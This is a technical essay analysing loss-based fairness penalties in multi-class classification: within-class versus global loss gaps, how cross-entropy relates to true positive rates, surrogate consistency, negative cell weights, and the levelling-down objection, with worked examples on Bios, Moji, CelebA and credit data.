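A model developer can penalise differences in loss between groups within a class separately from differences between classes. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, do this in two stages. For each class with two groups, they take the average loss and add the gap between the groups' losses, multiplied by κ_mid and by both groups' shares of the class. They then combine two classes in the same way, using a second setting, κ_out, for the gap between classes. Their framework also allows measures of risk other than average loss.

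With the values used in the experiments, κ_mid = 1 and κ_out = 0.5, the objective for the four-cell example is 0.424. Moving both losses in class B to 1.20 lowers it to 0.409, so closing the gap between groups always counts, even though class B remains far worse than class A. Neither κ can exceed one, which also keeps every cell's weight from becoming negative. The drawback is that gaps in rare classes count for less. The 0.4 gap in class B adds about 0.015 to the objective, while the 0.1 gap in class A adds about 0.021. By contrast, both of Shen and colleagues' penalties ignore class size when adding up the distances.

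Some evidence suggests that mixing the two kinds of difference makes the fairness goal harder to reach. Jung and colleagues tried a version of FairDRO that chose one set of weights across all cells instead of separate weights within each class. Its trade-off between accuracy and TPR gaps was worse on every dataset they compared except Adult. However, their training loss already gave all cells equal weight, so rare classes needed less protection than in ordinary training. Han and colleagues similarly explain that the global penalty was less fair than the within-class one in one case because it was also dealing with class imbalance.

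### Should every class have the same loss?

Making losses more equal across classes is most justified when a class does badly because it is rare. Ordinary training can neglect such a class because its errors add little to the average loss. Ferrari and Bacciu (2021), in *Addressing Fairness, Bias and Class Imbalance in Machine Learning*, argue that class imbalance and unfairness between groups have a common cause, since errors on well-represented examples outweigh errors on the others.

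For two-class problems, a single formula can correct for a rare class or for under-represented cells, one at a time. If common examples outnumber rare ones nine to one and the task difficulty setting is 1, a rare example's weight is 9 raised to the power of the model's error. An error of 0.8 gives a weight of 5.8, and an error of 0.1 gives 1.25. The correction fades as the model learns and never reduces the weight of common examples. The global penalty instead adds or subtracts a fixed λ, however close a cell's loss is to the overall loss L.

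Ferrari and Bacciu also note that imbalance does little harm when the classes are easy to tell apart, or when even the smaller class has plenty of examples. A rare but easy class therefore needs no extra weight, which favours penalties based on loss over corrections based only on counts. Under the global penalty, however, such a class can lose weight because it is easy.

The main objection is that classes can differ in difficulty even when they are equally common, so a high loss alone doesn't show whether a class is neglected or just hard to recognise. In *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025), Pukowski and Osmani trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures in each of its 100 classes. Recall was 95 percent for motorcycles and 51 percent for boys. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*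 (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider range on the balanced ImageNet dataset, where one model's accuracy was 100 percent on its best class and 16 percent on its worst.

Suppose half of all texts belong to class C, which is always recognisable. The other half are split equally between classes D and E, which no classifier can tell apart because their texts are identical. Each class is also split equally between two groups that do not differ in any relevant way.

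The best possible model gives C a probability near one on C's texts, and gives D and E 50 percent each on theirs. The losses are close to 0 for C and 0.693 for D and E. The within-class penalty is zero because the groups have equal losses in every class. The global penalty is nonzero, and increasing its weight cannot reduce it by improving D and E together, since any model that does better on one does worse on the other.

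The only way to equalise the losses is to raise C's loss. Each cell of C has an ordinary weight of 0.25. The losses of C's two cells are below L and those of the four cells of D and E are above it, so S is 2 and the weight of each C cell becomes 0.25 − 1.5λ. If λ is below one sixth, this weight is positive and training still lowers C's loss. If λ is above one sixth, the objective is lowest when C's loss is also 0.693. At that loss, the model gives the correct class a probability of only 50 percent for texts that it could identify with certainty. The overall loss doubles from 0.347 to 0.693, with no improvement for D or E.

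Equal losses are therefore of little value on their own. A model that gave each of the 28 occupations in Bios a probability of 1/28 would have a loss of 3.33 on every biography, and both penalties would be zero. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) warns that penalising only the variance of losses can lead to such a uniform model. Its method minimises the spread of losses while keeping the average loss below a chosen limit. Shen and colleagues' objectives have no such limit, so only the ordinary loss discourages uniform predictions, and it has less influence as λ grows.

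In practice, many hard classes still have room to improve. Zhu and colleagues found that hard classes tend to have more varied internal representations. They designed a method that makes each class's representations more compact and, for hard classes, requires a wider margin between the correct class and the others. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 56.7 to 61.9 percent in the hardest third of classes and from 84.5 to 85.9 percent in the easiest third, which still left a gap of 24 percentage points. Two methods that gave more weight to examples the model got wrong slightly lowered accuracy in the hardest third.

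Pukowski and Osmani also found that repeating existing pictures of hard classes made almost no difference, but adding new pictures from an image generator narrowed the gap in recall between easy and hard classes from 16.5 to 13.8 points on CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy rose slightly in most of their tests. Repeating examples is much like giving them more weight, which is all the global penalty can do. The comparison is not exact, because Pukowski and Osmani used large image networks on balanced data, while Shen and colleagues trained small classifiers on fixed text representations, and the Bios classes are far from balanced. Extra weight is more likely to help where ordinary training has neglected a class than where the examples are hard to tell apart.

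If a class stays hard, so that both groups' losses on it remain above the overall loss L throughout training, the penalty never acts on the gap between them.

One possible remedy is to compare the loss on each class with the lowest loss a model could achieve on it. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) takes a similar approach to predicting how a treatment's effect varies between people, using data from several sites. Minimising the largest raw error can make a model fit the noisiest sites too closely, so the method uses regret, the amount by which the error exceeds the best achievable error. Regret is harder to define for classes because a model that always predicts "surgeon" has zero loss on surgeons, which makes the best achievable loss on any single class zero. A usable benchmark would have to come from a model that performs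 well across all classes together, such as one trained without a penalty, but that model may perform poorly on the rare classes.

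## Does an equal loss mean an equal true positive rate?

Equal losses do not guarantee equal TPRs. Two groups can have the same average loss in a class even if the model recognises every member of one group and only 80 percent of the other. Loss and TPR are still related, because a low loss limits the number of mistakes, and equal losses do mean equal TPRs if the model's probabilities are spread out in the same way in both groups.

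### The argument from loss to TPR

Shen and colleagues justify the within-class penalty with a short derivation for two classes and two groups. Among the true members of class 1, the cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to class 1. The derivation treats this average as an estimate of −ln P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), and treats that in turn as −ln TPR. The difference between the groups' losses then becomes

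|L(1,0) − L(1,1)| ≈ |ln(TPR₀ / TPR₁)|,

where TPR₀ and TPR₁ are the TPRs of groups 0 and 1. The right-hand side is zero when the TPRs are equal, and so is |TPR₀ − TPR₁|. The paper concludes that minimising the loss difference is roughly equivalent to minimising the TPR difference.

An equal loss does not guarantee an equal TPR, partly because the loss averages the negative logarithm of each person's probability, which generally gives a different result from averaging the probabilities first. The two surgeons in the earlier example have an average loss of 0.452 and an average probability of 0.675, but −ln 0.675 is only 0.393. The loss is always at least as large as the negative logarithm of the average probability, and the two are equal only if everyone in the cell has the same probability. A few confident mistakes can make them very different. If 100 people all have a probability of 0.90,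 the loss is 0.105. If one person's probability drops to 0.0001, the loss nearly doubles to 0.196, but TPR falls by only one point.

The average probability can also differ from the share of correct decisions, because the model picks the most likely class. A probability of 0.51 therefore counts as much towards TPR as 0.99. The average probability would equal the expected share of correct decisions if the model picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

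Accurate probabilities don't remove this problem. Suppose a model correctly gives half of all texts a 90 percent chance of belonging to class 1 and the other half a 10 percent chance. Nine tenths of the true members of class 1 are in the first half, so TPR is 90 percent. The average probability for those members, across both halves, is 82 percent, and their average loss is 0.325, which would be a TPR of 72 percent under the derivation.

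These errors matter less when they are similar in both groups, because they then tend to cancel in the difference. They cancel completely when the losses are equal and the two groups' distributions of log-odds differ only by a fixed shift. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are positive when the model favours the correct class. Any shift in them would change the loss, so equal losses mean the shift is zero and the TPRs are equal. But the penalty does nothing to give the two distributions the same shape.

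Training on batches causes a smaller problem. The derivation replaces the expected absolute difference between the batch losses with the absolute difference between the expected losses. With the standard error of 0.14 from the earlier batch example, the batch losses of two cells with identical true losses would still differ by about 0.11 on average.

### Ratios and differences

The last step of the derivation replaces a ratio of TPRs with a difference. Both measures treat equal TPRs as perfectly fair, but trained models rarely reach exact equality, and the two measures can rank unequal models differently. Suppose one model has TPRs of 10 and 20 percent for the two groups, and another has 70 and 95 percent. The first has the smaller difference (10 points against 25), but the second has the smaller log ratio (0.31 against 0.69). A penalty on the log ratio would emphasise classes with low recall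 more than GAP does, because GAP uses differences.

*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier et al., 2024) compares the two kinds of measure. Its ratio gap is the difference between two rates divided by the larger rate. Unlike the difference, the ratio gap depends on whether it is calculated from TPRs or miss rates. For TPRs of 98 and 99 percent, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio gap is 1.01 percent. The corresponding miss rates, which the paper uses to measure equal opportunity, are 2 and 1 percent. Their difference is still one point, but their ratio gap is 50 percent because the model misses members of one group twice as often as members of the other.

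Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing groups' rates by ratio rather than by difference, unless an application gives a reason to prefer differences. A small ratio gap guarantees a small difference, but when both rates are low, the difference can be small even if the ratio gap is large. They generated 1.5 million logistic regression models with random parameters and tested them on COMPAS and LIAR, a dataset for detecting false political statements. When they removed group membership and closely related features from the inputs, differences in miss rates became much smaller, but ratio gaps still ranged from zero to one.

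When the authors trained models with a penalty, it mattered little whether they penalised the ratio gap or the difference. On a plot of one measure against the other, the resulting models fell almost on the same line. The authors explain that a ratio penalty is a difference penalty with a different weight. Since λ already has to be tuned, replacing the ratio with the difference is probably the least harmful step in the derivation.

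### Equal losses with unequal TPRs, and the reverse

The table gives simple two-class examples of how weakly loss and TPR can be related. Each row describes the members of one group who truly belong to one class.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Average probability | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everyone | 0.51 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 0.2 for a fifth, about 0.79 for the rest | 0.51 | 0.67 | 80% |
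| 0.2 for a fifth, 0.9 for the rest | 0.41 | 0.76 | 80% |
| 0.99 for everyone | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100% |

If the two groups in a class are like the first two rows, their losses are equal and the within-class penalty is zero for that class. Yet the model recognises everyone in one group and misses a fifth of the other. The penalty does nothing to close this 20-point gap in true positive rate.

If the groups are like those in the first and last rows, they have equal TPRs but their losses differ by 0.50. The penalty gives more weight to the group with probabilities of 0.6 and less to the other, although the model already makes the right decision for everyone. This could reduce accuracy elsewhere without improving equal opportunity.

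The first and third rows are worse still, because the group with the higher loss also has the higher TPR. The penalty moves weight towards the group with a TPR of 1 and away from the group with the lower TPR, so it can widen the TPR gap while narrowing the loss gap.

Other surrogates have similar problems. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, give two examples for demographic parity, using the average signed distance from the decision boundary as the surrogate. In one, the surrogate gap is zero but the acceptance rates differ by 25 percentage points. In the other, the acceptance rates are equal but the surrogate gap is 0.5, so a strict limit on the surrogate would reject a fair classifier. To fix this, they derive upper and lower bounds on the real gap from the surrogate values, then tighten the training limits until the bounds guarantee an acceptable real gap. This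 requires two surrogates, one for each direction of unfairness.

### What a low loss guarantees

A simple bound also connects cross-entropy to TPR. With two classes, the model can miss a true member only if it gives the correct class a probability of one half or less. Each miss therefore adds at least ln 2, or about 0.693, to the total loss, and correct decisions can't add less than zero. Dividing by the number of people in the cell gives

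miss rate ≤ L(y,a) / ln 2.

Since TPR is one minus the miss rate, a cell with a loss of 0.10 has a TPR of at least 86 percent. If neither group's loss is above 0.10, their TPRs can't differ by more than about 14 points. At 0.05, the limit is about 7 points.

The bound depends on the larger of the two losses, not on the difference between them. With losses of 0.05 and 0.10, the TPR gap is at most 14 points, but with two equal losses of 0.50 it can reach 72. Once both losses are above 0.693, making them equal puts no limit on the gap. The model could then narrowly miss everyone in one group and recognise nearly everyone in the other, with a few very confident mistakes raising the second group's loss to match the first's.

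The losses alone cannot give a tighter guarantee. If about 14 percent of one group have a probability just below 0.5 and the rest have one close to 1, the group's loss is about 0.10 and its TPR is about 86 percent. A group whose members all have a probability of 0.905 has the same loss and a TPR of 100 percent.

The bound is too loose to explain how well the penalty worked on Moji. A model trained with the within-class penalty classified about 75 percent of the balanced test tweets correctly, so at least one cell had a miss rate of 25 percent or more. For that cell's class, the bound on the TPR gap can't be below 25 points. The measured GAP was about 11 points, compared with about 40 after ordinary training. Narrowing the loss gap can evidently reduce TPR gaps in practice, but the reasons depend on the data and the model.

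The bound also holds with more than two classes, because a class with a probability above one half is always the most likely one. However, loss is then a weaker guide to whether an individual decision is correct. With two classes, a loss below 0.693 means a correct decision and a loss above it means a mistake. With 28 occupations, a surgeon to whom the model gives a 0.30 probability of being a surgeon is classified correctly if no other occupation reaches 0.30, although the loss is 1.20. If "surgeon" gets 0.45 and "physician" gets 0.55, the surgeon is misclassified, although the loss is only 0.80. A correct decision can have a loss of almost 3.33, the value for a uniform guess. Differences in loss between women and men in Bios may therefore reflect how the model spreads probability among the wrong occupations as well as how often it is right.

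### When a surrogate leads to the best decisions

A surrogate can measure TPR poorly for a particular model and still lead training to a model that makes good decisions. Song and colleagues worked out when this happens in problems with two classes and two groups. They start from a true objective that combines errors with the TPR difference, replace both parts with surrogates, and ask whether the best model for the surrogate objective makes the same decisions as the best model for the true one. If it does, they call the surrogate objective fairness-aware Fisher consistent. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every possible input its own score.

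In their setting, the model predicts the favoured class when its score t is above zero. The conditions involve only the slopes of the surrogates at t = 0, where the decision changes. Let G₊ and G₋ be the accuracy losses for people who are and are not in the favoured class, and let F₁ and F₀ be the fairness surrogates for true members of the favoured class in each group. The objective subtracts λ times the fairness surrogate. For all of the paper's equal opportunity examples, the conditions reduce to

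F₁′(0) − F₀′(0) < 0

G₊′(0) − G₋′(0) = F₁′(0) − F₀′(0)

αG₊′(0) + (1 − α)G₋′(0) = 0,

where a false positive costs α and a miss costs 1 − α. The first condition makes the fairness term push in the intended direction, and the third makes the accuracy loss reflect the costs of the two errors. In the general version, the second and third conditions have extra terms that depend on λ divided by the share of people in the favoured class.

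The second condition determines how heavily fairness is weighted against accuracy. Cross-entropy with equal costs has slopes of −½ and ½, which differ by −1, so the slopes of the fairness surrogate must also differ by −1. If that surrogate were twice as steep, training would produce the best decisions for a weight of 2λ instead of λ. This change in weight matters if λ has a meaning fixed in advance, but not if a developer tries several values and measures the TPR gap for each.

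#### The size of λ

A large λ can also leave the surrogate objective with no minimum. The paper's equal opportunity examples use a fairness surrogate that is linear in the score, so making scores more extreme can lower it indefinitely. Cross-entropy grows only about as fast as the score, so above a certain λ, which depends on the data, it rises more slowly than the fairness term falls. An exponential accuracy loss puts no such limit on λ, because it eventually outgrows any linear term.

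In a simulation of equal opportunity with the exponential loss, Song and colleagues varied λ and the two cost settings one at a time, with 20,000 examples and 20 repetitions. The shortfall from the best achievable objective was smallest at the values their theory specifies. In a simulation of demographic parity with cross-entropy, the shortfall was small when λ was below its limit, which was 1.18 for that data, and rose steeply above it.

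They also trained models to predict serious credit delinquency among 150,000 borrowers, with borrowers under 25 as one group and everyone else as the other. They used age in the penalty but not as an input to the model. Without a penalty, a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary and a safety margin, had a TPR gap of 12.7 points. At λ = 0.9 the gap fell to 0.15 points and the cost of errors was almost unchanged, but at λ = 2 the gap was 48.9 points. Logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy, came closest to equality at about λ = 0.4, with a gap of 0.5 points.

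The near-zero gaps are less precise than they look. About 6.7 percent of borrowers became seriously delinquent, and about 2.2 percent of those, or roughly 217 people, were under 25. One person more or less changes that group's TPR by almost half a percentage point. The value of λ with the smallest gap was also selected on the same predictions used to calculate that gap. It is clearer that a moderate linear penalty removed most of a substantial gap with little loss of predictive performance, and that too strong a penalty created a gap several times larger.

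#### From signed to absolute differences

Song and colleagues' fairness term has a fixed sign, so it always favours one group, which is why the gap grew again at high λ. Their results do not cover absolute differences between losses, which the within-class penalty uses. Their main theorem also requires each group's part of the fairness surrogate to be convex, but when one group's cross-entropy loss is subtracted, that group's part is not convex.

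A direct argument gives a partial extension. Suppose group 1 has the higher loss in the favoured class throughout training, and consider only that class's penalty. With λ of weight moved from group 0's cell to group 1's, a flexible model with enough data predicts whichever class has more weight among people with the same features. That choice also minimises the weighted number of errors, which equals

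error rate + λ × (miss rate of group 1 − miss rate of group 0).

If all the weights are positive, training with a penalty on the signed loss difference therefore leads to the best decisions for a penalty on the matching signed difference in miss rates, with the same λ. Cross-entropy is a sound surrogate in this sense, despite the counterexamples.

The absolute value breaks the link, because the sign of the push then depends on which group has the higher loss, and that group can also have the higher TPR. If λ is large enough to make the losses equal, the same argument applies at the average shift in weights that keeps them equal, so no other model makes fewer errors with the same TPR gap. But that gap need not be zero, because the shift that equalises the losses is generally different from the one that equalises the TPRs.

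A developer who can vary λ can still use this result. Below the value that makes the losses equal, each λ gives a different trade-off between errors and the TPR gap, and one of the resulting models may have a smaller gap than the model with equal losses. It therefore makes sense for the developer to choose λ by measured TPR. The argument also assumes an unlimited choice of models, whereas small networks like Shen and colleagues' limit that choice.

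### Averages and distributions of scores

One alternative is to penalise the difference between groups in soft TPR, the average probability the model gives to the correct class. Soft TPR avoids the error that comes from averaging logarithms, and a confident mistake affects it much less than it affects the loss. As a person's log-odds rise, their probability p rises at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Their cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.5 and 0.99 at the same two points. A soft-TPR penalty therefore concentrates on borderline cases, where a small change can alter the decision, while a loss penalty concentrates on people the model gets badly wrong.

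Soft TPR can still differ from TPR. With two classes, an average probability of m is compatible with any TPR from about 2m − 1 to 2m, within the limits of zero and one, so an average of 0.6 allows a TPR anywhere from about 20 to 100 percent. In the table of examples, the group with a probability of 0.6 for everyone has the lowest average probability but a TPR of 100 percent. A soft-TPR penalty would favour this group over either of the groups with a TPR of 80 percent, even though its TPR is already higher.

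Matching the whole distribution of probabilities removes this ambiguity. If the true members of a class have the same distribution of probabilities in both groups, then with two classes their losses, soft TPRs and TPRs are all equal, and the TPRs stay equal if the developer moves the decision threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use a measure of the distance between two distributions p and q,

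D(p, q) = −ln[ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ],

which is zero only when the distributions are the same. They estimate it by comparing every pair of predictions in a batch, so the extra work grows with the square of the batch size.

Their experiments compare this penalty with one on average predictions. Both penalties cover everyone in each group, whatever their true class, so the results are indirect evidence about equal opportunity. The experiments do not include a soft-TPR penalty. The table shows the equal opportunity gap in percentage points for three datasets, averaged over ten runs. ACS-I, like Adult, is a dataset for predicting income.

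| Dataset and protected attribute | No penalty | Matching averages | Matching distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 8.43 | 20.15 | 2.27 |
| Adult, race | 9.25 | 2.16 | 0.44 |
| COMPAS, gender | 11.41 | 6.78 | 0.44 |
| COMPAS, race | 19.44 | 7.04 | 1.48 |
| ACS-I, gender | 2.13 | 5.37 | 0.90 |
| ACS-I, race | 7.42 | 4.53 | 1.35 |

Matching distributions left a smaller gap than matching averages in all six cases. Matching averages more than doubled the original gap in two of them, both involving gender and income. Liu and colleagues attribute these increases to the difference between demographic parity and equal opportunity. That difference explains why matching averages across everyone can fail, but not why matching distributions across everyone succeeds, since it also aims at demographic parity. On Adult with gender, matching distributions gave higher accuracy than matching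 averages (83.3 percent against 82.4 percent), though both were below the 85.6 percent reached without a penalty.

The figures may not all be differences in TPR, because the paper defines the gap in terms of the model's predictions and notes that researchers sometimes calculate it after turning probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Some improvements also differ slightly between the paper's text and its table. For example, the improvement for ACS-I with gender is 64 percent in the text but 58 percent in the table.

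In Song and colleagues' credit study, however, a linear term that compares only average scores nearly closed the TPR gap. Unlike the averages penalty in the table, this term covered only people who actually became delinquent, and its λ was chosen to give the smallest TPR gap. Restricting the comparison to true members may matter more than the choice between averages and distributions, but neither study tested the two choices separately.

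Matching distributions within each class would also penalise differences that don't affect the TPR, such as one group having probabilities of 0.6 and another 0.99. With more than two classes, matching the probability of the correct class would not be enough to equalise TPRs, because the decision also depends on the strongest competing class. Estimating the distributions requires several examples from every cell, but a batch of 2,048 Bios biographies contains fewer than one female rapper on average.

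## Does the penalty help the worse-off group or hold back the better-off one?

The penalty can do both. On Moji, the published scores imply that the within-class penalty raised the average true positive rate of the worse-off cells by at least 11.7 points and lowered that of the better-off cells by at least 5.9. If the penalty weight λ is large enough, training can lower its objective just by raising the better-off cell's loss.

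### When a cell's weight turns negative

With two groups, the better-off cell of a class has a weight of p(y,a) − λ in the objective, where p(y,a) is the cell's share of the data. While this weight is positive, lowering the cell's loss still lowers the objective, so training raises that loss only as a side effect of a change that helps other cells. If λ exceeds p(y,a), the weight is negative, and raising the cell's loss lowers the objective even if no other cell improves.

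Shen and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on Moji, where the largest cells have a share of 0.40.

| Cells | Share of data | Weight while the small cells have the higher loss | Weight while the large cells have the higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy AAE, sad SAE (large) | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Happy SAE, sad AAE (small) | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

Suppose happy AAE tweets have a loss of 0.3 and happy SAE tweets 0.8, as in the earlier example. The happy class then contributes 0.20 to the ordinary loss and 0.25 to the penalty, or 0.45 in total. Lowering the SAE loss to 0.3 would reduce the total to 0.15. Raising the AAE loss to 0.8 would also reduce the total, to 0.40, although the ordinary loss would have doubled and neither group would have gained. With λ = 0.15, raising the AAE loss would instead increase the total from 0.275 to 0.40.

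Even at λ = 0.5, lowering the small cell's loss by a given amount reduces the objective six times as much as raising the large cell's loss by that amount. Training should therefore be most likely to raise the large cell's loss when the small cell's loss is hard to reduce.

The large cell's negative weight is temporary if the losses meet. Once the large cell has the higher loss, its weight rises to 0.90 and the small cell's drops to −0.40. If the small cell had the higher loss in 65 percent of steps, both cells would have an average weight of 0.25. The large cell's average weight is negative only if the small cell has the higher loss in more than 90 percent of steps. But the losses can meet well above the large cell's original loss, so the large cell can still be worse off after its weight stops being negative.

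A negative weight on cross-entropy, like a positive one, acts most strongly on people the model already gets wrong. Training can therefore raise a cell's loss by making the model's wrong predictions there more confident, which doesn't change the cell's TPR.

On Bios, λ = 0.01 is larger than many cells' share of the training data. Shen and colleagues report that the eight most common occupations account for 188,000 of the 257,000 training biographies. The other 20 occupations are split into 40 cells, with an average share of about 0.67 percent. A cell of that size gets a weight of −0.33 percent when it is better off and 1.67 percent when it is worse off. Among rappers, both cells' shares are smaller than λ, so whichever gender has the lower loss gets a negative weight. Among nurses, only the men can get a negative weight, because only their share is smaller than λ.

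### Keeping only half of the penalty

For two groups, the within-class penalty on a class is the higher loss minus the lower one. Shen and colleagues tested each half separately. The "max" version adds λ times the higher loss, which increases only the worse-off group's weight. The "min" version subtracts λ times the lower loss, which reduces only the better-off group's weight. They made corresponding versions of the global penalty and tuned λ separately for each version. The scores are averages over ten runs.

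| Version | Bios λ | Bios macro F1 | Bios micro F1 | Bios GAP | Moji λ | Moji micro F1 | Moji GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class, full | 0.01 | 72.07 | 81.52 | 12.80 | 0.5 | 75.03 | 10.83 |
| Within-class, max | 0.05 | 72.09 | 79.95 | 8.98 | 2 | 75.92 | 13.79 |
| Within-class, min | 0.005 | 53.17 | 76.66 | 19.22 | 0.4 | 75.33 | 14.50 |
| Global, full | 0.005 | 75.11 | 81.74 | 12.72 | 0.5 | 75.20 | 11.49 |
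| Global, max | 0.005 | 75.37 | 81.89 | 12.47 | 2 | 76.31 | 16.47 |
| Global, min | 0.0001 | 75.95 | 82.19 | 16.74 | 0.2 | 76.27 | 18.01 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that both methods "perform best in their original formulations". On Moji, the full versions have the smallest gaps, and changing λ further did not reduce the gaps of the half versions. But the full versions are also the least accurate in each set of three, by up to 1.1 points.

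The Bios results don't support the conclusion. The max version of the within-class penalty has a much smaller GAP than the full version and the same macro F1, but its micro F1 is 1.6 points lower. The max version of the global penalty is slightly better than the full version on all three measures, though the difference in GAP is smaller than the variation between runs.

It's tempting to infer that helping the worse-off group works on Bios and holding back the better-off group does harm. But the half versions change more than that. If a class has losses a and b, then

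max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|

−min(a, b) = −½(a + b) + ½|a − b|.

The max version is therefore a penalty on the gap with a weight of λ/2, plus an extra λ/2 of weight for every cell, whatever its size. On Bios, λ = 0.05 gives a gap penalty of 0.025, two and a half times as strong as in the full version. It also adds 0.025 to the weight of each of the 56 cells, a total of 1.4, which is more than all the ordinary weights together. Giving cells more equal weight can reduce bias, and reweighting alone achieved a GAP of 8.58 on Bios. Much of the max version's success may come from this balancing or from its stronger gap penalty. Running the full version at λ = 0.025, with and without the extra cell weights, would separate these explanations.

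The min version has the opposite problem, because it takes λ/2 of weight away from every cell. If λ is larger than a whole class's share of the data, raising both groups' losses in that class lowers the objective without limit. Rappers make up about 0.35 percent of the Bios training data, less than the λ of 0.5 percent, so a model could keep lowering the objective by making "rapper" ever less likely for everyone. The full version's objective can't fall without limit, because neither the ordinary loss nor the penalty can be negative.

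Shen and colleagues suggest that the min version does badly on Bios because giving less weight to well-classified examples harms performance, especially in minority classes. The missing lower limit is a more specific possible cause. The min version's macro F1 was 18.9 points below the full version's, about the drop that would result if five occupations went from perfect scores to zero. Scores for each occupation would show whether those for the rarest ones fell close to zero.

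The min version of the global penalty barely tests the penalty's effect, because its λ of 0.0001 is so small that its scores are almost identical to those of ordinary training, which has a GAP of 16.68.

### Who gained and who lost on Moji

Shen and colleagues report F1 and GAP but not the TPR of each group. We can estimate the TPRs on Moji because the four cells of its test set, one for each combination of class and group, are the same size. Accuracy, which equals micro F1 here, is therefore the average of the four TPRs. If the gap is equally large in both classes, the average TPR is half of GAP above the accuracy in the better-off cells and half of GAP below it in the worse-off cells.

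| Training | Accuracy | GAP | Estimated TPR, better-off cells | Estimated TPR, worse-off cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.09 | 40.21 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
| Within-class, full | 75.03 | 10.83 | 80.4 | 69.6 |
| Within-class, max | 75.92 | 13.79 | 82.8 | 69.0 |
| Within-class, min | 75.33 | 14.50 | 82.6 | 68.1 |
| Global, full | 75.20 | 11.49 | 80.9 | 69.5 |
| Global, max | 76.31 | 16.47 | 84.5 | 68.1 |
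| Global, min | 76.27 | 18.01 | 85.3 | 67.3 |

By these estimates, the full within-class penalty raised the TPR of the worse-off cells by about 18 points and lowered that of the better-off cells by about 12. The equal-gap assumption affects the sizes of these changes but not their directions. With two classes, the average gap must lie between GAP divided by √2 and GAP, so the rise was at least 11.7 points and the fall at least 5.9.

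On Moji, the full versions have smaller gaps than the max versions, and most of this difference seems to come from lower TPR in the better-off cells. For the within-class penalty, the full version's estimated TPR is 0.6 points higher than the max version's in the worse-off cells and 2.4 points lower in the better-off cells. For the global penalty, the differences are 1.4 and 3.6 points. This comparison depends on the gaps being similar in the two classes.

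Accuracy rose despite the losses in the better-off cells because the test set is balanced. In the training data, the better-off cells hold 80 percent of the tweets. With that mix in the test set, the estimated accuracy would have fallen from 84.2 to 78.3 percent.

The relation between training and test data matters for other fairness methods too. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) study methods that remove group information from a model's internal features. They prove that, if training and test data come from the same distribution, such a method cannot both remove information that ordinary training would use and keep everything useful for the task. The result doesn't cover loss penalties, but by similar reasoning, discouraging a useful clue lowers accuracy unless the clue stops working in the test data.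 On Moji, where the variety of English stops working as a clue in the test set, accuracy rose. On Bios, whose test set is also imbalanced, micro F1 fell by 0.7 points.

### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods achieve equality by levelling down. Suppose a cancer screening model detects 80 percent of cancers in one group and 60 percent in another. Lowering the first figure to 60 percent would satisfy equal opportunity, but more people in the first group would have an undetected cancer and nobody in the second would be better off. The gap would be zero, so reporting only the gap would make this look like a complete success.

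Even worse, every group can lose, with the better-off group losing more. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found this repeatedly on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They compared women and men on 13 labels and tested methods including resampling, adversarial training and penalties added to the loss. The existing methods reduced the TPR gap, but all of them lowered accuracy for both groups, and all but one lowered TPR.

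Their explanation is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly for both groups, so a penalty calculated on that data has almost nothing to correct. The gap on new data comes from differences in how well the model generalises to each group, which the penalty doesn't measure. The penalty can still disturb training, perhaps by adding noise to the gradients, and a model that is worse overall often has a smaller gap.

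This did not happen on Moji, where the worse-off cells clearly gained. Shen and colleagues trained only two small layers on top of a fixed language model and stopped early, which limits how closely the classifier can fit the data. The risk would be greater if a developer retrained the whole language model with the same penalty, because a network that large might fit the training set almost perfectly.

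Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging methods by the accuracy of the worst-performing group, and improving that group's data. They generated new training images by blending similar faces. With 10,000 original images, this raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 85.68 to 85.93 percent, but the TPR gap grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Judged by GAP alone, this would be a failure, even though the worse-off group gained slightly.

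They also divided people into cells by both gender and label, as Shen and colleagues' method does. On the full training set of 160,000 images, directing new images to the worst cell raised its accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 percent and cut the TPR gap from 22.0 to 12.3 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

### Can equality be worth having by itself?

One reply to the objection is that levelling down can help the worse-off group when people compete for something scarce. In the earlier example, a classifier finds 60 of 100 female surgeons and 320 of 400 male surgeons. If a recruiter randomly invites 30 of the surgeons it finds, an average of 4.7 will be women. If the TPR for men fell to 60 percent, the classifier would find 240 men, and the average would rise to 6 women, even though the classifier would still find only 60 women.

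Raising the TPR for women to 80 percent would also give an average of 6, and the recruiter would have more surgeons to choose from, so levelling up is still preferable when possible. If the recruiter contacted everyone the classifier found, levelling down would not benefit women, just as in cancer screening.

A second reply appeals to how an inequality arises. Some egalitarians object to unequal treatment because it wrongs people, whether or not removing it would improve anyone's position. On this view, an employer who knowingly uses a tool that misses qualified women more often than qualified men does something wrong, even if equal treatment would help nobody. The argument is stronger when the employer is responsible for the difference than when one group's cases are harder to recognise. It also supports equality as one consideration among several, which the harm from missed cancers could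 still outweigh.

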